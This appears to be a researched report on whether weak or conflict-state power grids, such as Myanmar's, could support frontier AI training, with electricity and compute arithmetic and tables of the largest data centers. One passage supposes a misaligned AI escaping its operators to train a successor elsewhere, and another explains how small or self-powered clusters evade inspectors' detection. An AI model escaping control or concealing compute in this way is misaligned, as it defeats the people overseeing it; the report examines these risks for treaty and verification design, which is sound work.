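# Could the Power Grids of Fragile States Carry Frontier AI Training?

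## Why ask whether a fragile grid could power AI training?

Companies train their largest AI models in data centers full of specialized chips, and a single data center can use as much electricity as a city. The largest known AI site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images and permits, estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts. Myanmar's entire national grid delivers about 3,400 megawatts at its best hours, according to the electricity minister's figures in Eleven Myanmar's *LNG Power Boost Lifts Daily Output to 3,400 MW, Eases Load-Shedding Nationwide* (2026). The Memphis hardware could take more than a third of that, not counting the power needed for cooling.

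Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking from early November, lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Estimates for single sites are rough, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Even at the lower figure, a single site would need more than a quarter of the power a whole country gets.

So Myanmar could not host a site the size of Colossus 2 without blacking out much of the country. But developers can train capable models at far smaller sites, and a group that wanted to train a dangerous model beyond the reach of the law might not need the largest site in the world. The important question is therefore how large a training run a weak grid could carry.

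### Territory that no agreement reaches

The question comes from proposals to limit AI development by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would plausibly lead to human extinction. Under their plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in any training run and monitor large stocks of AI chips.

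They argue that a halt must cover every country, because anyone outside it would continue developing AI. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns this into legal duties. Each party would have to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent it in "non-Party states and jurisdictions".

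A government can carry out duties like these only in territory it controls. Myanmar's government could sign an agreement and still be unable to send inspectors into land that armed groups hold. A breakaway region governs itself, although most states do not recognize it. The state with the legal claim to the region can sign but has no police there, and the local authority, which does have police, may find that nobody accepts its signature.

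Several threat scenarios make use of such gaps. A criminal network might train a model for fraud or hacking. A developer might move abroad to avoid a ban. A misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) might escape its operators and look for somewhere to train a successor. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the agreement, worries that even a state inside it could secretly move research to an unmonitored area, and that a few expert researchers who relocated could make a large difference to a program there. These scenarios are hypothetical and not equally plausible, but they all require electricity.

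Myanmar is the obvious place to start because it has a national grid of some size, a civil war, and large areas outside government control. Breakaway regions such as Abkhazia, which most states regard as part of Georgia, have much smaller grids and often depend on a patron or a neighbor for some of their power. Conflict states are a third case, in which war has damaged the power stations and lines or divided them between rival authorities.

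Laos belongs in the comparison because its policing is weak but its electricity is comparatively plentiful. It is not a war zone, and it sells hydropower to its neighbors. If a lack of electricity is what keeps large training runs out of lawless places, that barrier should be lowest in Laos.

Besides electricity, a developer would need chips, cooling, network links, engineers and money. A grid with spare power is no evidence that the developer could get any of them.

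### Is electricity a control point?

Some people who work on AI safety see energy as a natural place to exert control because a large power supply is hard to hide or move. Someone can copy a model onto a drive and carry it across a border, but a hundred-megawatt supply requires substations, transformers, transmission lines and, in most countries, permits. Each of these gives an authority a chance to ask what the load is for, refuse it, or cut it off later.

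Energy use can also help inspectors find an undeclared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists power grid analysis as one detection method, because 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. But according to the same passage, a determined state might generate substantial power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

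In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small an AI computing site must be to escape detection. A 10-megawatt site can still mostly be found, because it needs heavy cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1 megawatt, the cooling resembles the rooftop equipment of a hotel or hospital. At 100 kilowatts, the whole cluster fits in a 12-meter container, and its power demand looks like that of any mid-sized business. They also point out that monitoring power use requires the utility's cooperation, and that an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity.

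The need for cooperation matters in these territories because a utility that answers to an armed group is unlikely to hand its customer records to foreign inspectors. The idea of energy as a control point contains two claims. The first is that somebody can refuse the connection, which is a weak claim wherever nobody enforces the rules or the person who would enforce them is a partner in the business. The second is that a grid can supply only so much power. A grid that cannot produce another 100 megawatts cannot sell them to anyone, whatever the buyer pays or threatens, and that limit holds whether or not there is a government.

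The opposing worry is that the quantity needed will shrink. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how states outside an agreement could keep improving chips and algorithms, so that ever smaller clusters could advance dangerous capabilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the related problem that developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. If that technique keeps scaling, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade, and most plans to govern AI through its hardware depend on being able to detect it.

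The power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, while the energy needed to reach any given level of capability has been falling quickly. Frontier training is therefore becoming harder for weak grids to support, while matching earlier frontier models is becoming easier. Better chips account for part of the fall in energy needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a fixed power supply would support about ten times as much computation after five years, provided its owner could keep buying the newest chips.

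Most of the MIRI team's answer depends on that proviso. The team expects a state with little computing power to need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage. Meanwhile, the coalition would control the few companies able to make advanced chips, and the chips already outside its reach would wear out. Rules against assisting banned research would still apply to people who went abroad. If a project came close to superintelligence, the coalition could escalate from sanctions to seizing or disabling the hardware. The team relies mainly on chips as the barrier, and electricity plays a small part.

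*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an alliance of major powers could change the incentives of a government that did not take the danger seriously. This argument is persuasive for a state with trade to lose but less so for a militia or criminal network already under sanctions, and it is hard to see how it applies to an escaped AI.

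Much of the disagreement is about how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous. A weak grid is a serious obstacle if only runs near the frontier are dangerous, but hardly an obstacle if runs a thousand times smaller are dangerous too.

### Measuring computation and electricity

A floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 for recent frontier models, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and works out that if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second the job would take about 400 million years. (Scher and colleagues would ban any run above 10^24, a hundredth of that size.)

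Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the draft treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion. A single chip at that speed would need about 3,200 years to complete a frontier training run, so developers use hundreds of thousands at once. Because chip models differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

*Training* sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. A *frontier training run* is the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its time. The term excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, which together use many times as much computation. *Inference* is using the finished model to answer a request. By Ostrovsky's figures, a chatbot's reply takes on the order of 100 trillion calculations, so one frontier training run takes as much computation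 as roughly a trillion replies. The difference between training and inference matters for the threat scenarios because a group that steals or downloads a finished model can run it on a modest power supply.

Electricity has a similar pair of measures. *Power* is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured here in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt is 1,000 MW. *Energy* is the total electricity used over time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A cluster drawing a steady 100 MW for 90 days would use 216,000 MWh. Power limits how many chips can run at once, and energy use rises with the amount of computation they complete.

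The minister's figures for Myanmar show why both are necessary. He gave output as about 3,400 MW and 60,000 MWh a day. A grid running at 3,400 MW around the clock would produce nearly 82,000 MWh, so 3,400 MW must be close to the daily peak, and the average is about 2,500 MW. Training runs day and night for weeks or months, so average output is a better guide than the peak, and output in the worst hours matters more than either.

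A data center's *IT power* is the electrical capacity its computing hardware needs. *Facility power* adds cooling and other overhead, and Epoch AI usually assumes that at peak it is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. On that basis, Colossus 2 would need between 1,500 and 1,750 MW, close to half of Myanmar's highest output. Both terms describe capacity, and a site's average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

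Power stations can also deliver less than they were designed to. *Installed capacity* is their combined output if they all ran as designed, and *available capacity* is what they can deliver now. Myanmar has 6,725 MW installed, but damaged lines and substations and a shortage of domestic gas had cut output to around 3,000 MW before a new gas plant opened in January 2026. The installed figure would be misleading even without those problems, because the state outlet Myanmar Digital News puts output under full operation at only about 4,000 MW.

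*Headroom* is available capacity minus existing demand, and in Myanmar it is negative. The electricity ministry admitted in May that it could meet only about 70 percent of public demand, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Myanmar Struggles to Meet Rising Electricity Demand* (2026). If that share holds at the peak, when 3,400 MW is available, demand is about 4,900 MW and headroom is about minus 1,500 MW. This estimate is rough because the two figures are from different months and the ministry did not specify whether it meant peak demand or energy over the year.

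Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so an operator with negative headroom has to disconnect some customers, which engineers call *load shedding*. Myanmar's ministry began a new rotation of cuts on October 5, 2026, after the rains ended and temperatures rose. Xinhua's *Myanmar begins rotational power distribution amid rising dry-season demand* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that an imbalance could suddenly shut down power plants or cause faults on the main transmission lines, and the whole national system could then fail.

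Headroom is the power a grid can offer a new customer without taking it from anyone else. A grid with negative headroom could still run a training cluster, but every megawatt would come from customers who are already short of power, and whoever controls the switches would decide which ones. A general or militia commander with a share in the profits could keep a cluster running while a nearby town had no electricity. If someone has enough force to impose such cuts, the limit on the cluster is the grid's available capacity rather than its headroom.

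## How much electricity does a frontier training run draw?

The largest training runs with a published power estimate are those for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025. Both took place at a Memphis data center with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Developers have since moved to larger clusters and to chips that each need more power. Their announcements suggest that one of the biggest runs of 2026 drew at least 260 to 300 MW at its peak. That is still far less than the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, because a site of that size runs many jobs at once.

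### From 22 MW to 150 MW

Most of the historical data comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, and Epoch AI. Its figures are for peak facility power.

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing 22 MW. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at the first Colossus site, where power draw peaked at about 150 MW, roughly seven times as much. Fortune (2024) reports the same figure as the Memphis utility's estimate of the most that Colossus would use.

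According to the white paper, the cluster drew 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand. That peak must be about 3,000 MW, so one American city's electricity system is nearly as large as Myanmar's national grid at its best hours. Even in Memphis, xAI did not rely on the grid alone. According to Epoch AI, Colossus appears to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines while Grok 4 was in training.

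How fast power draw grew between GPT-4 and Grok 3 depends on when GPT-4's training ended. The white paper dates it to early 2023, but in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that it finished around August 2022. xAI completed the main phase of Grok 3's training in early January 2025. Power grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year if Brockman's date is right, or about 2.6 if the white paper's is. The lower rate matches the trend that EPRI and Epoch AI found across the largest models since 2018.

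The power figure for Grok 4 is less certain than the one for Grok 3. By May 2025 xAI had doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips and 300 MW, but it is unclear how many of those chips were online for the run.

The run's total energy is easier to estimate. Epoch AI starts from 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one chip running for an hour). An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The other hardware in the cluster multiplies that by 2.03, and cooling and power conversion multiply it by another 1.2, for a peak of about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, so the whole run uses about 310,000 MWh, which Myanmar's grid delivers in five days.

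For the same total energy, the run could have drawn an average of 128 MW for about 102 days on 100,000 chips, or 256 MW for 51 days on 200,000. Epoch AI cautions that the number of chip-hours is based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

Some capable models have needed far less power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 MW. V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests, though its training used about a tenth as much computation.

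### Why power grows more slowly than computation

Training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 20 times as much computation as GPT-4, but drew only seven times as much power. This is partly because newer chips do more computation per watt. The run may also have been longer, since Grok 3 trained for perhaps 120 days and GPT-4 reportedly for 90 to 100. Spreading the same computation over twice as many days requires half as many chips, and therefore less power.

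EPRI and Epoch AI put these factors into a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

In recent years, training computation has grown by a factor of about 4 a year, run length by 1.26 and energy efficiency by 1.4. Dividing 4 by the product of 1.26 and 1.4 gives 2.27, which is close to the directly measured annual growth in power.

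The forecast to 2030 assumes that computation keeps growing 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. The lower assumption for efficiency growth is 33 percent a year, midway between the 26 percent trend for a broad set of chips and the 40 percent trend for the most widely used AI chips. The higher assumption, 52 percent, adds one doubling of efficiency over five years as developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster for a chip to process.

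They assume that training runs will lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year from now on, down from 26 to 50 percent in the past. Many runs already last about 100 days, and developers want to release new models before their competitors do. There is also a ceiling of around 14 or 15 months, because a longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips and algorithms. If developers cannot take more time, they have to use more chips at once, so power demand grows faster than before.

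The formula gives growth of 2.9 times a year if efficiency and run length increase slowly, and 2.3 times a year if they increase quickly. Sampling all three inputs at random gave a central estimate of 2.6 times a year, with 80 percent of results between 2.2 and 2.9.

The largest training runs drew about 100 MW each in early 2025 and are forecast to draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Five years of growth at the forecast rates from exactly 100 MW would give about 5 to 20 GW, so the published range implies a starting point nearer 80 MW. A run at the 2028 level would take 30 to 60 percent of Myanmar's highest output.

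This method has acknowledged weaknesses. The three inputs affect one another. A developer who cannot lengthen a run might accept less computation instead of building a larger cluster, and one who gets more efficient chips might do more computation instead of saving power. The data also lag by at least several months, because developers rarely reveal when a run starts.

More seriously, the forecast does not model how much electricity anyone could supply. The authors are unsure that a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030 even if a developer wants one. More than doubling every year means growing more than a thousandfold in a decade, and they expect the growth in computation to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s". If it slows earlier, the 2030 range is too high. The 2028 forecast extrapolates fewer years ahead, and construction already under way supports it. As of July 2026, Ostrovsky still expected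 frontier training to need around 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continued.

### The largest sites in late 2026

Colossus 2 and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, both passed a gigawatt in 2026. The table lists the five largest known sites in late November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
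| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These figures are for IT power, whereas the white paper's figures for training runs are for facility power. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power becomes about 1,150 MW of facility power with the 1.4 multiplier that Epoch AI uses by default for most companies. That is close to the 1.2 GW that Abilene's developers planned for the whole site.

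Such sites grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces the Memphis site from cleared land in February 2025 to 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June 2026. By late November 2026, its capacity was more than five times what it had been in October 2025.

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computation per megawatt has risen about 40 percent a year, the same as the trend in chip efficiency.

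Projects known to be under construction will not keep up that pace. A further doubling would require a site of about 2,500 MW by September 2027. The largest project on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Three others should be complete that year: New Carlisle at 1,925 MW, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico at 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 1,632 MW. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW in 2027. The list includes only projects that have broken ground, so a larger one could still appear.

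Plans also slip, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. By that estimate, about a quarter of the planned power will be actively used. The share should be higher for the projects on Epoch AI's list, which leaves out those that exist only on paper.

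### Estimating power from fans and chips

Companies seldom publish a site's power capacity, so outsiders infer it. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and at most modern AI sites the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.

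The analysts add up the capacities of the cooling units to get the cooling capacity of the whole site. Power supplies and lighting also produce heat, so they divide the total by an overhead factor to get IT power. For facility power, they use the lower multiplier of 1.2 only for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and used the model to estimate their capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same number. But the estimate can be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

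When the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI prefers to multiply the chip count by the server power per chip, and then by 1.14 to account for the remaining computing hardware. SpaceX's stock-market filing listed about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI interprets the 210 MW as server power, which gives 239 MW of IT power after multiplying by 1.14. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had independently counted 119 chillers at the site in August 2025 and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough to cool about the same number of chips.

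The usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would put Colossus 2 between 890 and 1,740 MW. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because the site is so well documented. At Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI's database is also missing some sites. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Amazon's standard data centers are harder to identify because they have no obvious external fans, and sites below 100 MW attract less notice.

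### Why a site's capacity is not a run's draw

Several companies can share one site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. How customers divide a site's capacity is often secret. A site's users also change. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus, where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Most of a single company's computing power is used for work other than final training runs. OpenAI's total capacity, across all the sites it rents, grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI split that capacity roughly evenly between serving users and research. In estimates Ostrovsky presents, final runs account for less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research computing.

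Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site, Fairwater Atlanta, could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the computing hardware at Colossus 2 would draw 750 to 1,000 MW on average. The cluster keeps drawing power after a training run ends, because the chips are too expensive to leave idle and the owner gives them other work. A training cluster is therefore a permanent load for the utility, though its demand can swing sharply within seconds.

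A run can also be larger than any one site. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and Google has reportedly built training clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that by 2027 frontier runs would need 5 GW spread over several sites, which would be much faster growth than the historical trend. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers.

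In principle, a developer could use the same approach to divide a run among several weak grids, none of which could carry it alone. But the sites have to exchange model updates throughout training, which requires extensive fiber-optic links. Delays between distant sites also make training less efficient. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they turn to this method. Some projects train models on computers scattered around the world, but at a much smaller scale than frontier runs.

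### What did the largest runs of 2026 draw?

No developer appears to have disclosed the power draw of a frontier run from 2026, and outside estimates are hard to find. In August 2026, the chart in Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's database of models, still put the largest run at "over one hundred megawatts".

Chip counts allow a rough estimate of the power used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI said the training run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The site is almost certainly Abilene, because no other Texas Stargate site had any operating capacity when Epoch AI surveyed them in April. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were Grace Blackwells, the family that includes the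 GB200, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

If 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 need 239 MW of IT power, 100,000 need about 217 MW. Cooling and other overhead raise the facility's peak draw to between 260 and 305 MW. If the average draw was three quarters of the peak, as in the Grok 4 estimate, the run averaged about 195 to 230 MW. These figures are minimums because OpenAI gave only a minimum number of chips. Every additional 10,000 chips would add 26 to 30 MW at the peak. With the minimum number of chips, the run would have used about a quarter of Abilene's present IT power.

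The same arithmetic can be used to check rumors. R&D World repeated a claim that xAI was training Grok 5 on more than 200,000 chips at Colossus 2 "drawing approximately 1 gigawatt". That would be about 5 kilowatts per chip, around twice what a GB200 needs with its full share of cooling. Whoever made the claim probably mistook the site's planned capacity for the power the run was drawing.

At the white paper's growth rates, the largest run would have reached about 330 to 490 MW by mid-2026. The Astra estimate is below that range but is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the chip count is a minimum and another company may have trained something larger without disclosing it.

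OpenAI's next run could be much bigger. PC Gamer also reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor. If those chips need as much power as GB200s and OpenAI uses all of them for one run, that run would draw between 1.0 and 1.2 GW, reaching the white paper's 2028 forecast early.

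## How much training can a given power supply support?

The amount of training that a site can complete is a simple product:

training compute = facility power × time × FLOP per joule

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. FLOP per joule is the amount of arithmetic a site completes for each joule its supply can deliver, including the share that goes to cooling and networking. It depends on three things:

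FLOP per joule = chip speed × utilization ÷ facility watts per chip

*Utilization* is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. According to EPRI, most large training runs reach 30 to 40 percent.

### A worked example with H100s

An H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, it completes about 396 trillion.

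Each chip also needs its share of the building's power. Epoch AI's *Estimation* starts from the chip's rated 700 watts and multiplies by 1.82 for the rest of the server and the network, then by about 1.14 for cooling and other overhead. The result is 1,452 watts. EPRI rounds to 1,500 watts, which is also what 150 MW for 100,000 chips comes to at the first Colossus site. (The 1.7 kilowatts in the Grok 4 energy estimate includes larger allowances for both kinds of overhead.)

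At 396 trillion FLOP per second and 1,500 watts per H100, each joule supports about 2.6 × 10^11 FLOP. A 10 MW supply can deliver 7.8 × 10^13 joules in 90 days, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, and the run would require about 6,700 H100s.

OpenAI needed 22 MW to train GPT-4 because it had older chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100s, and an H100 is about three times as good as an A100.

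With average draw at three quarters of the peak, as in the Grok 4 estimate, the 10 MW run would use around 16,000 MWh.

### Current chips and smaller numbers

In Epoch AI's estimates for sites with newer chips, IT power divided by computing capacity is 845 watts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, 809 at Abilene, 827 at Fairwater Atlanta and 878 at Prometheus, all of which use mainly Nvidia chips. The figure is 1,268 watts per H100-equivalent at New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips.

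With a multiplier of 1.4 for cooling and overhead, the four Nvidia sites need between 1.13 and 1.23 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent. A separate calculation gives a similar figure of 1.07 kilowatts. It combines Epoch AI's estimate that a site built around Nvidia's GB200 systems needs 2.44 times the power of its chips alone with EPRI's rating of Nvidia's B200 chip at 1,000 watts and 2.27 times the speed of an H100. A round figure of 1.2 kilowatts is reasonable for current chips.

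The improvement on 1.5 kilowatts is larger than it looks, because the two figures are based on different assumptions about cooling. With the 1.4 multiplier, an H100 would need 1.78 kilowatts, and current chips would use about a third less. The higher multiplier is probably the better guide for a hot country, because cooling equipment uses more power in hot weather.

The number format matters more than the chip generation. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers at 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use them. In theory, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles FLOP per joule. EPRI doubts that developers get the full benefit, since lower precision can make training less effective and utilization may fall.

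The table gives the total FLOP that each supply could support over 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

| Facility power | H100s, 16-bit | Current chips, 16-bit | Current chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 2.1 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 MW | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 30 MW | 6.2 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 100 MW | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 |
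| 300 MW | 6.2 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 1,000 MW | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5.1 × 10^27 |

These totals assume a competent operator and a supply that never fails. They are proportional to utilization, and 40 percent is the top of EPRI's range. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. A group working with smuggled chips and an improvised network would probably be near the bottom of the 15 to 35 percent range. At 15 percent, the 10 MW example falls from 2 × 10^25 to under 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

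Total training compute is also proportional to run length, so each day lost to outages reduces it. At 10 MW, a 30-day run would give about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A run of 180 days, the length of Falcon-180B's and the longest disclosed among recent large models, would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A 15-month run would reach 10^26 FLOP.

A group that cannot buy better chips faces less of the competitive pressure that keeps commercial training runs short. It could partly make up for a small power supply by training for longer, though it would still miss any improvement in algorithms that came after the run started.

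### Where the largest models fall

Grok 4's training run is the largest with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Under the table's assumptions, completing a run of that size in 90 days would require about 240 MW of H100s using 16-bit numbers, or just under 100 MW of current chips using 8-bit numbers.

xAI seems to have done better than the first of those figures. Spreading 5 × 10^26 FLOP over the estimated 246 million chip-hours gives 565 trillion FLOP per second for each H100. That is 57 percent of the chip's 16-bit speed, which would be unusually high, but only 29 percent of its 8-bit speed. Either xAI used 8-bit numbers for much of the run or one of the two estimates is off.

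For 2026 models, the totals are even rougher. The power figures for Colossus 2 imply that one GB200 is equivalent to about 2.6 H100s. OpenAI used at least 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, and 100,000 would equal about 257,000 H100s. Assuming that many ran for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, training took an estimated 0.8 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.6 × 10^27 with 8-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the time OpenAI released Astra. The estimate for Astra is lower, but more chips or a longer run would raise it to that level.

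### Capable models trained on a few megawatts

DeepSeek reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 GPUs. At 1.5 kW each, they would need 3.1 MW, in line with EPRI's estimate of about 3 MW. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 30 percent utilization, the 2,048 GPUs would finish it in 57 days.

Two later models that anyone can download took only slightly more computation. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They describe both models as close to the frontier at the time. A run the size of gpt-oss-120B's would need about 2.4 MW of H100s for 90 days with 16-bit numbers, or about 1 MW of current chips with 8-bit numbers.

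Financial disclosures provide more evidence about lean development. When they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai reported their spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimated from these figures that final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million, each over a 12-month period.

Denain and Wu assume that an hour on one H800 costs between $1.50 and $3. At those prices, MiniMax's final runs took 11 to 21 million chip-hours. Between 1,200 and 2,400 chips running all year could supply that, and the facility would need 1.8 to 3.6 MW. The same calculation gives 1.5 to 3 MW for Z.ai. Each figure covers all of the company's final runs in Denain and Wu's sample, and one model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's total.

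Compute estimates for open-weight models released in 2026 are harder to find, so the minimum power needed to train a model close to today's frontier is unclear. The 2025 examples are now well behind the best models, but they show that a few megawatts could be enough to train a model that was competitive when it was released.

Training compute is also an imperfect guide to a model's ability. According to Transformer, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in pre-training (the main phase, in which a model learns from a vast body of data). xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result. A developer with little electricity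 would have to rely on skill instead.

### The cost of finding out what works

The power needed for a final training run does not include the power used for the experiments that come before it. In 2024, final runs accounted for only about 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing.

Together, the three companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on all research computing as on final runs. At the same H800 prices, MiniMax's whole research budget would pay for 5,400 to 10,700 chips running all year, which would need 8 to 16 MW. The chips Z.ai's budget would pay for would need 12 to 25 MW.

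These shares measure spending, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more failed jobs and waiting. Experiments' share of FLOP is therefore probably smaller than their share of spending. For a power supply, though, chip-hours matter more than useful calculations, because a chip in an inefficient experiment still draws power.

If final training runs took up the same share of a 10 MW cluster's chip time as they did of these companies' spending, they would get between 35 and 82 days a year. On H100s, that would be 0.8 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for at most about one GPT-4-sized run each year.

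A group that copies known methods might need fewer experiments, because it could read published research or train on a stronger model's answers (*distillation*). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final runs fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

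### How fast the requirement falls

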